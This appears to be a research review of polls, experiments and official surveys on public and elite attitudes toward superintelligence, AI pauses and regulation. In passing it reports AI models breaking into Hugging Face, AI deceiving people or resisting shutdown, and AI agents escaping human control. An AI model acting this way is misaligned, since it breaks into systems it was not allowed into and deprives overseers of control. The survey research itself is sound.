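Polls on superintelligence mostly ask about one policy at a time, and each defines the technology differently. The most detailed is the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), for which Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm, surveyed 2,000 adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the descriptions that respondents read before answering. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, and "expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks.

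In that survey, 64% said superhuman AI should never be developed or should wait until it is proven safe and controllable. That includes 30% who chose "never", so about a third of adults would accept it once those conditions were met. For expert-level AI, the combined figure was 57%, including 17% who chose "never". Only 5% wanted either technology developed as quickly as possible.

People also rated several approaches to advanced AI separately. "Slow, heavily regulated" development had 73% support and an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe had 64%, so at least 37% of adults supported both. Those adults could want a pause first and regulated development afterwards, but the poll doesn't show which they would choose if they could have only one.

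Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults in July and August 2025. The polling company told them that "some experts" had proposed pausing the development of AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. Of those surveyed, 67% supported a pause, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. Attributing an idea to experts makes it sound more credible, and Verasight did not mention that other experts disagree.

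Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) covers a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, on the bill announced by Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar. Of the more than 1,300 likely voters surveyed, 68% supported the bill, as did 63% of Republicans. Data for Progress published the results the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so they mostly or entirely reflect opinion before the resignation drew attention. The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI, and support for the bill as a whole doesn't show which part respondents favored.

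Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters a year after its survey for the Future of Life Institute. Of these voters, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

| Poll | AI in question | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Never develop it, or wait until it is proven safe and controllable | 64% chose one of these |
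| Verasight, summer 2025 | Can outperform humans at most tasks | Temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place | 67% for, 16% against |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | More powerful than any existing system | Temporary ban until proven safe, or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 (Common Dreams) | In the bill, AI able to surpass human cognition and resist shutdown, plus "advanced" AI | Permanent ban on the first, temporary pause on the second | 68% for, 25% against |
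| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2026 (Mousicos) | Smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion | Companies building it | 58% against |

The conditions for ending a pause differ as much as the definitions. Verasight's pause would end once stronger regulations were in place, and the one described by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders would end once a federal regulator had set safety rules. Someone who mainly wants regulation could support either. A ban that lasts until AI is proven safe is much stricter, because researchers might never prove it. This may be one reason two-thirds of people support a pause in one poll while only a fifth choose a ban over standards in another.

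The drop from 64% in Bryson Gillette's earlier survey to 58% in its later one does not show that opposition fell. The earlier figure includes people who would allow superhuman AI under certain conditions, and the two surveys covered different populations.

### Self-improving AI

No national poll published by early December 2026 appears to have asked Americans what the government should do about AI systems that improve themselves or carry out AI research. The closest questions, in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, were about risks rather than policies. In that survey, 59% of adults considered "systems improving without human permission" a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, and 64% considered "systems improving beyond human intervention" a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

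Self-improvement scored lowest of the six risks listed for expert-level AI and second lowest of the six for superhuman AI, though all the scores were within about five points of each other. Respondents had just read that superhuman AI would improve its own capabilities and design even better AI systems, so the answers may overstate how many people think of this risk unprompted.

The survey also tested belief in something close to an intelligence explosion. Respondents read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, because the systems could speed up their own improvement. According to Bryson Gillette, few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. Most were therefore worried about superhuman AI without accepting the argument that makes automated AI research seem urgent.

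In a poll by the magazine *The Argument*, voters opposed bans on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). AI research involves a lot of software engineering, but the result is poor evidence of voters' views on self-improving AI because a question about automating an industry brings jobs to mind.

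Polls on superintelligence can't measure attitudes to AI doing AI research, because AI systems already do a growing share of that research without being superintelligent. A more useful question would offer a choice between a specific rule, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, and leaving the decision to the companies.

### Sponsors, easy agreement and missing costs

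Many of these polls come from groups with a position to promote. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and the AI Policy Institute has a sister advocacy group. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reported that voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails to no regulation by 81% to 6%, a result that seems intended for candidates worried about their races.

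The best defence of the AI Policy Institute's polling is that it publishes every question, so outsiders can check its claims about party differences and data centers. In 2023 it also had YouGov repeat some of its questions, with similar results. This is reassuring about the institute's panel, but it could not reveal bias in the questions because YouGov used identical wording. Sponsors also shape results by choosing what to ask. The AI Policy Institute made people choose between a pause and regulation, which the Future of Life Institute never did, and the policy the AI Policy Institute preferred won.

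The Institute for Family Studies' *the artificial politics of artificial intelligence* describes respondents who thought the survey they were taking was biased in favor of AI, which is not the bias that critics expect. The institute argues that many Americans hate AI with a passion that multiple-choice answers can't capture. It bases this on written comments that it did not formally code, and people with strong feelings are more likely to write comments.

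The AI Policy Institute's opt-in sample may also be unusual in ways that weighting does not fix. In that sample, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's probability panel, younger people were more pessimistic than older people. This contrast is a reason for caution about the age figures, but it doesn't prove that the sample is skewed, because the two surveys asked different questions.

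Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, is a more serious problem for polls that ask about one policy at a time than for polls that make people choose. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 adults supported making companies publish safety-test results, 89% supported independent review before deployment, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system. The possible answers ran from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with no option for people who weren't sure. When Verasight asked who should have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were not sure.

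In Bryson Gillette's survey, 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both. Forced-choice questions avoid this problem because respondents can't choose both sides.

Polls that make people choose between policies don't solve the problem of unfamiliarity, since people can choose between options they have never thought about. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. The AI Policy Institute's survey asked whether Congress should write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small federal office that tests frontier models. About 80% had an opinion, having read a paragraph about the office moments earlier. Support of 64% in such a case is a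 first reaction to a description and could change once a real campaign begins.

The Future of Life Institute argues in its defence that better-informed people want tighter rules. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do, and 72% of high scorers said that superhuman AI should never be built or should wait for proof of safety, compared with 49% of low scorers. But some questions asked whether AI can already deceive people or act to prevent its own shutdown. People who follow warnings about AI are more likely to answer those correctly, so the test partly measures concern about AI. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced were more open to development led by technology companies.

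Perhaps the biggest weakness is that questions leave out the downsides of a policy. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, so at least 47% of adults both valued that benefit and supported an immediate pause. They were not asked how long a delay in new treatments they would accept. The AI Policy Institute gave respondents arguments for and against some proposals. Voters supported mandatory safety testing before release by 71% to 13% after reading claims that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Support for government testing focused on national security was lower, at 59% to 23%. Because these are different policies, the gap does not show how much the arguments mattered. Measuring that would require a randomised test.

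Even a clear preference may have little political effect. Jain reports that in *The Argument*'s poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues.

### Findings from neutral pollsters

Support for binding rules remains strong in polls by universities and news organisations. Respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll overwhelmingly supported independent safety standards, even if they slowed development. In July and August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 adults to weigh arguments on both sides. Many were persuaded that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favored all five domestic proposals, which Congress was then considering. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and speed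 to stay ahead of China. About 8 in 10 preferred careful development, and about 2 in 10 preferred speed.

Neutral polls also confirm that a halt is less popular than milder measures. More people chose slowing down than stopping when Quinnipiac offered both, and CBS News found the same preference. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% chose stopping, somewhat more than the 21% who chose a ban in the AI Policy Institute's survey, but Quinnipiac's stop option required only that someone be able to evaluate the systems' safety. Findings of majority support for banning or pausing superintelligence lack similar confirmation because they come from advocacy groups and commercial polling firms whose questions did not offer regulation as an alternative.

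Support for international cooperation is less secure. The AI Policy Institute found that voters favored working with other countries on shared safety standards by 55% to 26%, and Republicans by 49% to 33%. But when Fox News asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, they split almost evenly, and most Republicans favored acting independently.

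## Experiments on what changes opinions about AI policy

Headlines about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, modestly strengthen people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They do not reliably make people less worried about present harms such as bias and lost jobs. When people choose between ways of regulating AI, they prefer proposals that aim at safety to those that aim at innovation. There is much less evidence that changes in survey answers last or affect how people vote.

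### What random assignment adds

A poll can show that people who fear AI want stricter rules, but not that frightening people would increase support for those rules, because fearful people also differ from relaxed ones in other ways, such as age, politics and news habits. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts. With enough people, the groups are alike on average in everything else, including traits that nobody measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the text is the likely cause.

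The estimated effect is the average answer in the group that saw the text minus the average in the control group. With 1,000 people in each group and support near 50%, the margin of error on that difference is about 4.4 percentage points, so researchers need large samples to detect small effects. Random assignment doesn't make a sample representative, so an experiment on volunteers can measure the effect on those volunteers well, but other people might react differently.

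Two experimental designs are common in research on AI policy. In an information or framing experiment, researchers give groups different facts, or present the same issue with a different emphasis, and compare their answers. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature adds to a package's appeal.

### Choosing between policy packages

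Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata ran it in December 2025 with at least 2,000 members of its online panels in each country. Everyone compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

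- **Objective:** strengthening people's safety against AI harms, or strengthening technological innovation in AI.
- **Rule-maker:** government authorities or technology firms.
- **Level:** national or international.

The main measure is how often people chose a proposal with a given feature, averaged over all combinations of the other two features. A feature that made no difference would score 50%, because people chose one proposal from every pair. Safety scored 12 points higher than innovation, or roughly 56% to 44%. Government rules scored only about three points higher than company rules, and the gap between international and national rules was about the same, in favor of international ones.

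The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety because both proposals had the same objective in about 43% of pairs, so the objective could not affect the choice. When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people must have chosen safety about 61% of the time.

People probably made many of these choices quickly. They picked the first proposal on the screen 55.8% of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal almost as much as aiming at safety did. This doesn't bias the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions. The preference for government rules is less certain, because it was three to four points weaker on the first topic than on the second and third, and may have been close to zero at the start. The order of topics made no clear difference to the preference for safety.

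Americans clearly preferred safety to innovation, and government rules to company rules, but had no clear preference between national and international regulation. The preference for safety was weakest in India and China, and in China it was not statistically significant. Brazilians slightly preferred company rules to government rules.

Before the experiment, respondents placed AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". Safety had a substantially larger advantage among people on the risk side than among those on the opportunity side. The two groups differed less on who should make the rules and at what level. People who saw AI as a risk also supported regulation more strongly in general, by 0.63 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for age, education, income and other traits. Left-right ideology made little difference. Social position mattered more.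 Safety's advantage was 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these.

The experiment randomly assigned the features of the proposals but not how respondents saw AI, so these comparisons don't show that a frightening story would make someone favor safety rules. Lundgren and Tallberg also did not ask about frontier models or automated AI R&D. Respondents who chose safety gave up only a proposal to promote innovation, and the experiment did not mention delayed medicines or losing a lead to China.

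### Extinction and present harms

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

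The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, or to a control group that read no headlines. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Only the third study measured all three.

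On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third study was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In the third study, where the comparison is most direct, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

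One result does point towards distraction: in the second study, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and if all were false, three or four would still pass the usual 5% test by chance. After correction for this, the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The third study found a change of +0.11, and its p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A distraction effect as large as the second study's is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

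The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* accepts the finding and, as its title suggests, also argues that worry about one danger usually increases worry about others. The first study supports this idea, but the third does not confirm it. Because the control group read nothing, some of the effect could also come from simply reading about AI.

Making extinction seem more plausible does not necessarily make people want to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. People may come to believe in a distant danger and still care more about their children's schooling or their own pay.

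Campaigners may not have to choose between talking about current problems and future catastrophes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI risk. The most effective story began with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. It worked with men and women of both ideologies. However, focus groups are small and these had no control group, so they are better for finding promising messages than for measuring how much a message changes public opinion.

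### The Harvard event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI would threaten humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

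About 180 people attended, and 89 answered matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

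| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares conclude that a single event can change how people, particularly newcomers, perceive the risk. The change is too lopsided to be chance, but without a control group its cause is uncertain. People who have just heard an hour of discussion can guess which answer the speaker hopes for, and anonymity only partly removes the pressure to give it. Some might also have changed their answers after thinking about the subject on their own for an hour. Even if the event caused the change, the survey can't separate the effects of Soares's arguments, the counterarguments and the audience's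 questions.

The audience was also unusual. These people had chosen to attend an evening about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their average estimate beforehand was about three times the 16.2% average in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. That survey used similar wording but did not ask people to assume that companies went unimpeded. Sceptics who did not attend might have changed their views less, or in the other direction. About half of those present did not complete both surveys, so the results would exclude anyone who left early unconvinced. The familiarity figures are also weak because the survey asked about familiarity only afterwards, when people impressed by new arguments might well decide that they had known little before.

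A stronger design would invite a random half of the people who signed up and survey everyone. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab came closer to this design when it brought together 202 Americans to discuss Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers, and compared them with a control group of 273.

### The Maryland policy simulations

People in the University of Maryland's policy simulations read arguments on both sides before they decide. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the full script of the 2025 round, which drew on opt-in panels. Respondents read a briefing on each proposal, rated how convincing they found arguments for and against most of the proposals, and said whether they favored or opposed each one. Experts from each side of the debate reviewed the material, according to the Program's *Majorities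 of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The proposal with the most arguments would require new AI programs to pass a test before they are used for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. An argument for testing, which cited a case in which software wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud, convinced 84% of respondents, and 47% found it very convincing, the highest share for any of the ten arguments. The most convincing argument against testing, that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests, convinced 69%. At least 53% of respondents (84 + 69 − 100) found both convincing. The argument that caution would hurt innovation convinced 65% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats, yet 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats ended up in favor of testing.

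The previous round, by the Program for Public Consultation (2024), included a proposal more closely related to loss of control, an international treaty to ensure, among other things, that people can always shut down large-scale AI programs. The briefing explained that some experts feared uncontrollable AI and others found the fear unrealistic. The argument that no country could prevent such problems alone convinced 85% of respondents, and the argument that inspections would violate national sovereignty convinced 58%. In the end, 77% favored the treaty, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats.

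These surveys had no control group and did not ask for opinions before presenting the arguments, so they can't show how many people changed their minds. They can be roughly compared with the national survey of 2,509 adults in the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026), which repeated many of the same proposals. The description in the program's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) suggests that the national survey did not include the briefings and arguments.

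| Proposal | In favor after briefing and arguments | In favor in 2026, apparently without them |
|---|---|---|
| Test AI before it makes important decisions | 79% (Republicans 84%, Democrats 81%), 2025 | 78% (Republicans 78%, Democrats 82%) |
| Audit such AI already in use | 78% (Republicans 82%, Democrats 78%), 2025 | 74% (Republicans 73%, Democrats 77%) |
| Treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 74% (Republicans 75%, Democrats 77%), 2025 | 79% (Republicans 81%, Democrats 82%) |
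| Treaty regulating large-scale AI | 77% (Republicans 71%, Democrats 84%), 2024 | 77% (Republicans 78%, Democrats 82%) |
| New federal agency for AI | 74% (Republicans 68%, Democrats 81%), 2024 | 80% (Republicans 79%, Democrats 85%) |

Overall support differs by no more than six points in any row. Hearing the case against regulation evidently doesn't eliminate support for it, at least when people hear the case for it at the same time. But the surveys took place in different years, and the opposing arguments may cancel out, so a one-sided advertising campaign could have a larger effect.

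### Competition with China and warnings from insiders

A central argument against slowing down AI is that regulation would let rivals win. The closest test of this in the Maryland simulations was the argument that the weapons treaty would give an advantage to countries or terrorist groups outside it. In 2025, 65% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats found that argument convincing, but three-quarters of each party still favored the treaty. The argument did not mention China, and it also included the prospect of fewer civilian casualties and safer soldiers, so people may have been responding to those points instead.

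In a comparison of seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people preferred international rules to national ones everywhere except in China and the United States, the two leading AI powers. They suggest that opinion reflects each country's competitive position. This is plausible, but a comparison of so few countries can't rule out other explanations. In the Fox News poll, most voters preferred careful development to speed, but the poll can't show how many people the China argument swayed because everyone saw the same wording. To measure that, a pollster would have to give the argument to only a random half of respondents.

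A similar experiment is needed to test whether people respond differently to the same warning from an AI company employee, a university scientist or a politician, since the studies above did not vary the speaker. The result is hard to predict because employees know the technology firsthand, but most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. Someone who gives up company equity to speak out, as Jacob Coxon did, may be more believable than a chief executive.

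### From survey answers to political behavior

Hoes and Gilardi measured effects in the same sitting in which people saw the headlines, and Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience right after the event. To find out how long an effect lasts, researchers have to interview the treated and control groups again weeks later. Lasting change may be hard to produce, since Quinnipiac's polling figure for expected harm barely moved in 2026 despite warnings far more dramatic than five headlines. People may have forgotten the warnings, too few may have heard them, or equally effective replies may have offset them.

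Conjoint experiments have some record of predicting real votes. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) compared survey choices with Swiss referendums in which local voters decided whether to grant foreign residents citizenship. When surveys showed two applicants side by side, the estimated effects of applicants' characteristics were, on average, within about two percentage points of the effects in the real votes. The survey task closely resembled the ballot, though, and American voters rarely vote on AI rules directly. They choose between candidates who differ on many issues, and few voters rank AI among the most important.

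Some researchers measure behavior as well as opinions. Hoes and Gilardi gave participants the chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development, although their article analyses only perceptions of risk. An experiment registered in June 2026, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, combines questions about regulation with an offer to learn new skills. Accepting that offer would show career concerns more than political commitment.

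Party politics could also change the effects. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observe that AI has not yet become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies. If party leaders take firm, opposing positions, many voters may follow them, and an argument that now persuades Republicans and Democrats equally well could stop persuading one side. For now, experiments are reasonable evidence of how people would vote in a referendum on AI safety, but weak evidence of how they will vote for Congress.

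## Surveys of legislators and officials

Most officials who answer surveys about AI want the government to regulate it. Republicans and Democrats among them disagree more about how strict the rules should be than about whether to act. But there have been few such surveys, and few officials have responded to them. The academic surveys date from 2021 to 2023, before automated AI R&D became a political subject. The newer polls are small, and some don't report the number of respondents. None of these surveys appears to include a question about what the government should do about AI that builds its own successors.

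### State legislators in 2021 and 2022

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports the fullest survey of US legislators. The researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of just under 2%. Staff could answer on a legislator's behalf. The survey took place almost a year before ChatGPT's release and described AI with examples such as diagnosing skin cancer, blocking spam and recognising people in photos, so the answers concern everyday uses of AI rather than frontier models.

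| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a data privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Government needs to regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
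| Risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

Overall, 96% agreed that AI should be carefully managed, but few people would disagree with that. A forced choice between two statements was more informative, with 65% of legislators thinking it better to start regulating AI now than to wait until people know more about it.

The parties disagreed about the means. Among Republicans, 53% wanted the government to monitor AI and offer incentives without formal regulation, and 8% wanted to leave the matter to companies. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support building the government's own AI expertise.

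The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between the parties has to reach roughly 18 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the gaps on formal regulation, policing and weapons in the table are that large. Jacobson and colleagues interpret several of the small gaps as bipartisan agreement, but a survey of this size would often miss a real difference of ten points.

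### The 98% who did not reply

The usual margin of error for 129 people, about ±8.6 points, does not apply because the legislators effectively selected themselves. Those who cared about AI may have been more likely to reply.

A small difference in willingness to reply can change the result substantially. If a share *s* of all legislators holds a view and replies at rate *a*, while everyone else replies at rate *b*, the share among respondents is *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*). Suppose 2.4% of the legislators who wanted to regulate now answered the email, compared with 1.2% of the rest. True support of 48% would then appear as 65%. If the rest had instead been twice as likely to answer, the same 65% result would mean true support of 79%. The survey can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

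Jacobson and colleagues' respondents were similar to state legislators as a whole in their share of women, share of lower-chamber members and length of service. Republicans, however, made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Correcting for party raises support for formal regulation from about 48% to 51%. No similar correction is possible for interest in AI, because nobody knows how interested the other 7,226 legislators were. The sample also has no respondents from six states, including California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, and Texas.

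The party gaps are probably more reliable than the overall levels. If interest in AI affected replies from both parties in the same way, it would raise or lower both parties' figures and leave much of the difference intact.

### How AI becomes a party issue

Early AI bills in the states often had support from both parties. Jacobson and colleagues wanted to know why, and what might end it. They describe four partisan triggers, which are features of a debate that can turn a new issue into a party fight:

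- how people define the problem
- which policy tool they propose
- which groups take part
- which policy subsystem the issue belongs to

A policy subsystem is an established field, such as criminal justice or insurance, with its own lobbies, experts and long-running disputes. AI touches many of these fields, so a bill's supporters have some choice about where to place it. Jacobson and colleagues call it "subsystem shopping" when supporters choose the field where the politics are easiest.

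In 2019 Idaho became the first state to legislate on AI in pretrial risk assessment, where software helps decide which defendants can go free before trial. The bill's Republican sponsor, Chaney, at first wanted proof that the software was free of bias. Supporters told a committee that such tools could introduce racial bias, which tied the bill to a long-running argument about race and criminal justice. One representative denied that the bias existed. A spokesman for the state's criminal defence lawyers called the danger theoretical and said the existing bail system was the real injustice.

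Chaney then redefined the problem as secrecy, because nobody could see how the software weighted each factor. Legislators also removed the requirement to prove an absence of bias, but kept public access to the software's data and documents. The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, aided the bill by helping to draft it and testifying in favor. Risk-assessment software threatened its members' business, so Republicans heard an established industry asking for regulation. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union also helped by describing a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, which moved the discussion from criminal justice towards government use of AI in general. The original bill had only narrowly cleared the committee, but the amended one passed the legislature unanimously.

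Bipartisan agreement on disclosure rules may not extend to stricter regulation. Republicans may accept a disclosure rule to avoid stricter ones, while Democrats accept it as a first step. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants if AI will assess their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some of those employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity.

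The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they can't show how often party conflict stops bills from passing. They do suggest that both parties might accept a rule requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, since it would resemble disclosure rules they have already accepted. A new licensing agency might be more divisive because it would raise the question of the size of government, which already divided the legislators in the survey.

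### Local officials and congressional staff

Local officials became more favorable to regulation as AI became better known. In surveys from 2022 and 2023, most supported government oversight of AI. Democrats' support was stronger and more consistent, but Republicans moved towards majority support between the two years. If Republican state legislators moved in the same direction, the earlier survey's finding that 38% of them favored formal regulation is out of date.

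Many local officials also felt poorly informed and unprepared to make decisions about AI. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes a similar problem among members of Congress and their staff. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the publication that technical talent is scarce, especially on the right. State lawmakers also have more AI bills to consider. Legislatures considered roughly 150 between 2019 and 2022, and legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 in 2026 alone.

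Unlike British MPs, members of Congress seldom answer pollsters' questions about AI, though they give their views in hearings and letters. One exception was an internal survey by the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats. A super-majority of its members opposed using the annual defence policy bill to override state AI laws. The caucus used the result to announce an official position, so the survey was closer to a vote on a public statement than to a confidential poll.

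Congressional aides are easier to reach than legislators and do much of the drafting of laws, although their opinions can differ from those of the members they work for. In a CNCT Capitol Pulse survey covered in HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 57% of aides wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state regulation, while 37% wanted federal regulation only, which HillFaith describes as President Trump's approach. Republican and Democratic aides supported the combination almost equally. The word "reasonable" probably increased support for that option, if aides saw it in the question. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid for AI* (2026) covered the same poll in February and gave the average age of congressional aides as 27.

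Another CNCT survey asked whether government or private industry should regulate AI. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reported that 96% of aides to Democrats and 77% of aides to Republicans chose government. HillFaith's overall figure of 86% is the average of the two parties' percentages, which is correct only if equal numbers of aides from each party replied. HillFaith's articles on these two polls give no sample sizes, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

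Senior staff apparently see a need for federal AI rules but don't expect Congress to pass them soon. When the consultancy Penta asked federal policymakers and senior staff which areas most needed more federal regulation, AI was easily their top choice, according to its *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026). Yet Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that in April only 11% of senior congressional staff thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress, while 43% expected a law to protect children online. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to expect an AI framework (18% to 5%).

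These percentages may represent very few people. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) surveyed 85 senior staffers, 41 Democrats and 44 Republicans. If the April edition was about the same size, the 11% was nine or ten people, and the gap between the parties is borderline statistically significant. Even so, expectations were clearly low. The April survey also predates the employees' letter and the lab leaders' call for a slowdown, so staff may have become more optimistic since.

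### National security practitioners in 2026

The most detailed recent survey of officials comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports responses from 111 people, collected between April 30 and July 15. The institute sent 350 invitations, drawing on its professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 for completing the survey. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project.

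Most respondents (87%) worked or had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. They included retired generals and former senior officials of the National Security Council. Only about 16 had experience in Congress, as members, staff or employees of its support agencies, so the results are weak evidence of legislators' views.

The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and superintelligence as AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains. The median forecast for AGI was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected it by 2035. The median forecast for superintelligence was 2038, though 20 respondents thought AGI would never lead to it. Respondents were evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical.

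Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, and 87% put it at 10% or higher. Estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. Respondents may have had different scenarios in mind, since an AI agent that escapes from a test for a few hours and one that nobody can ever shut down are both outside human control.

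Respondents thought catastrophe was much less likely. Twenty-six percent saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many therefore think people could lose control of some AI systems without a disaster on that scale.

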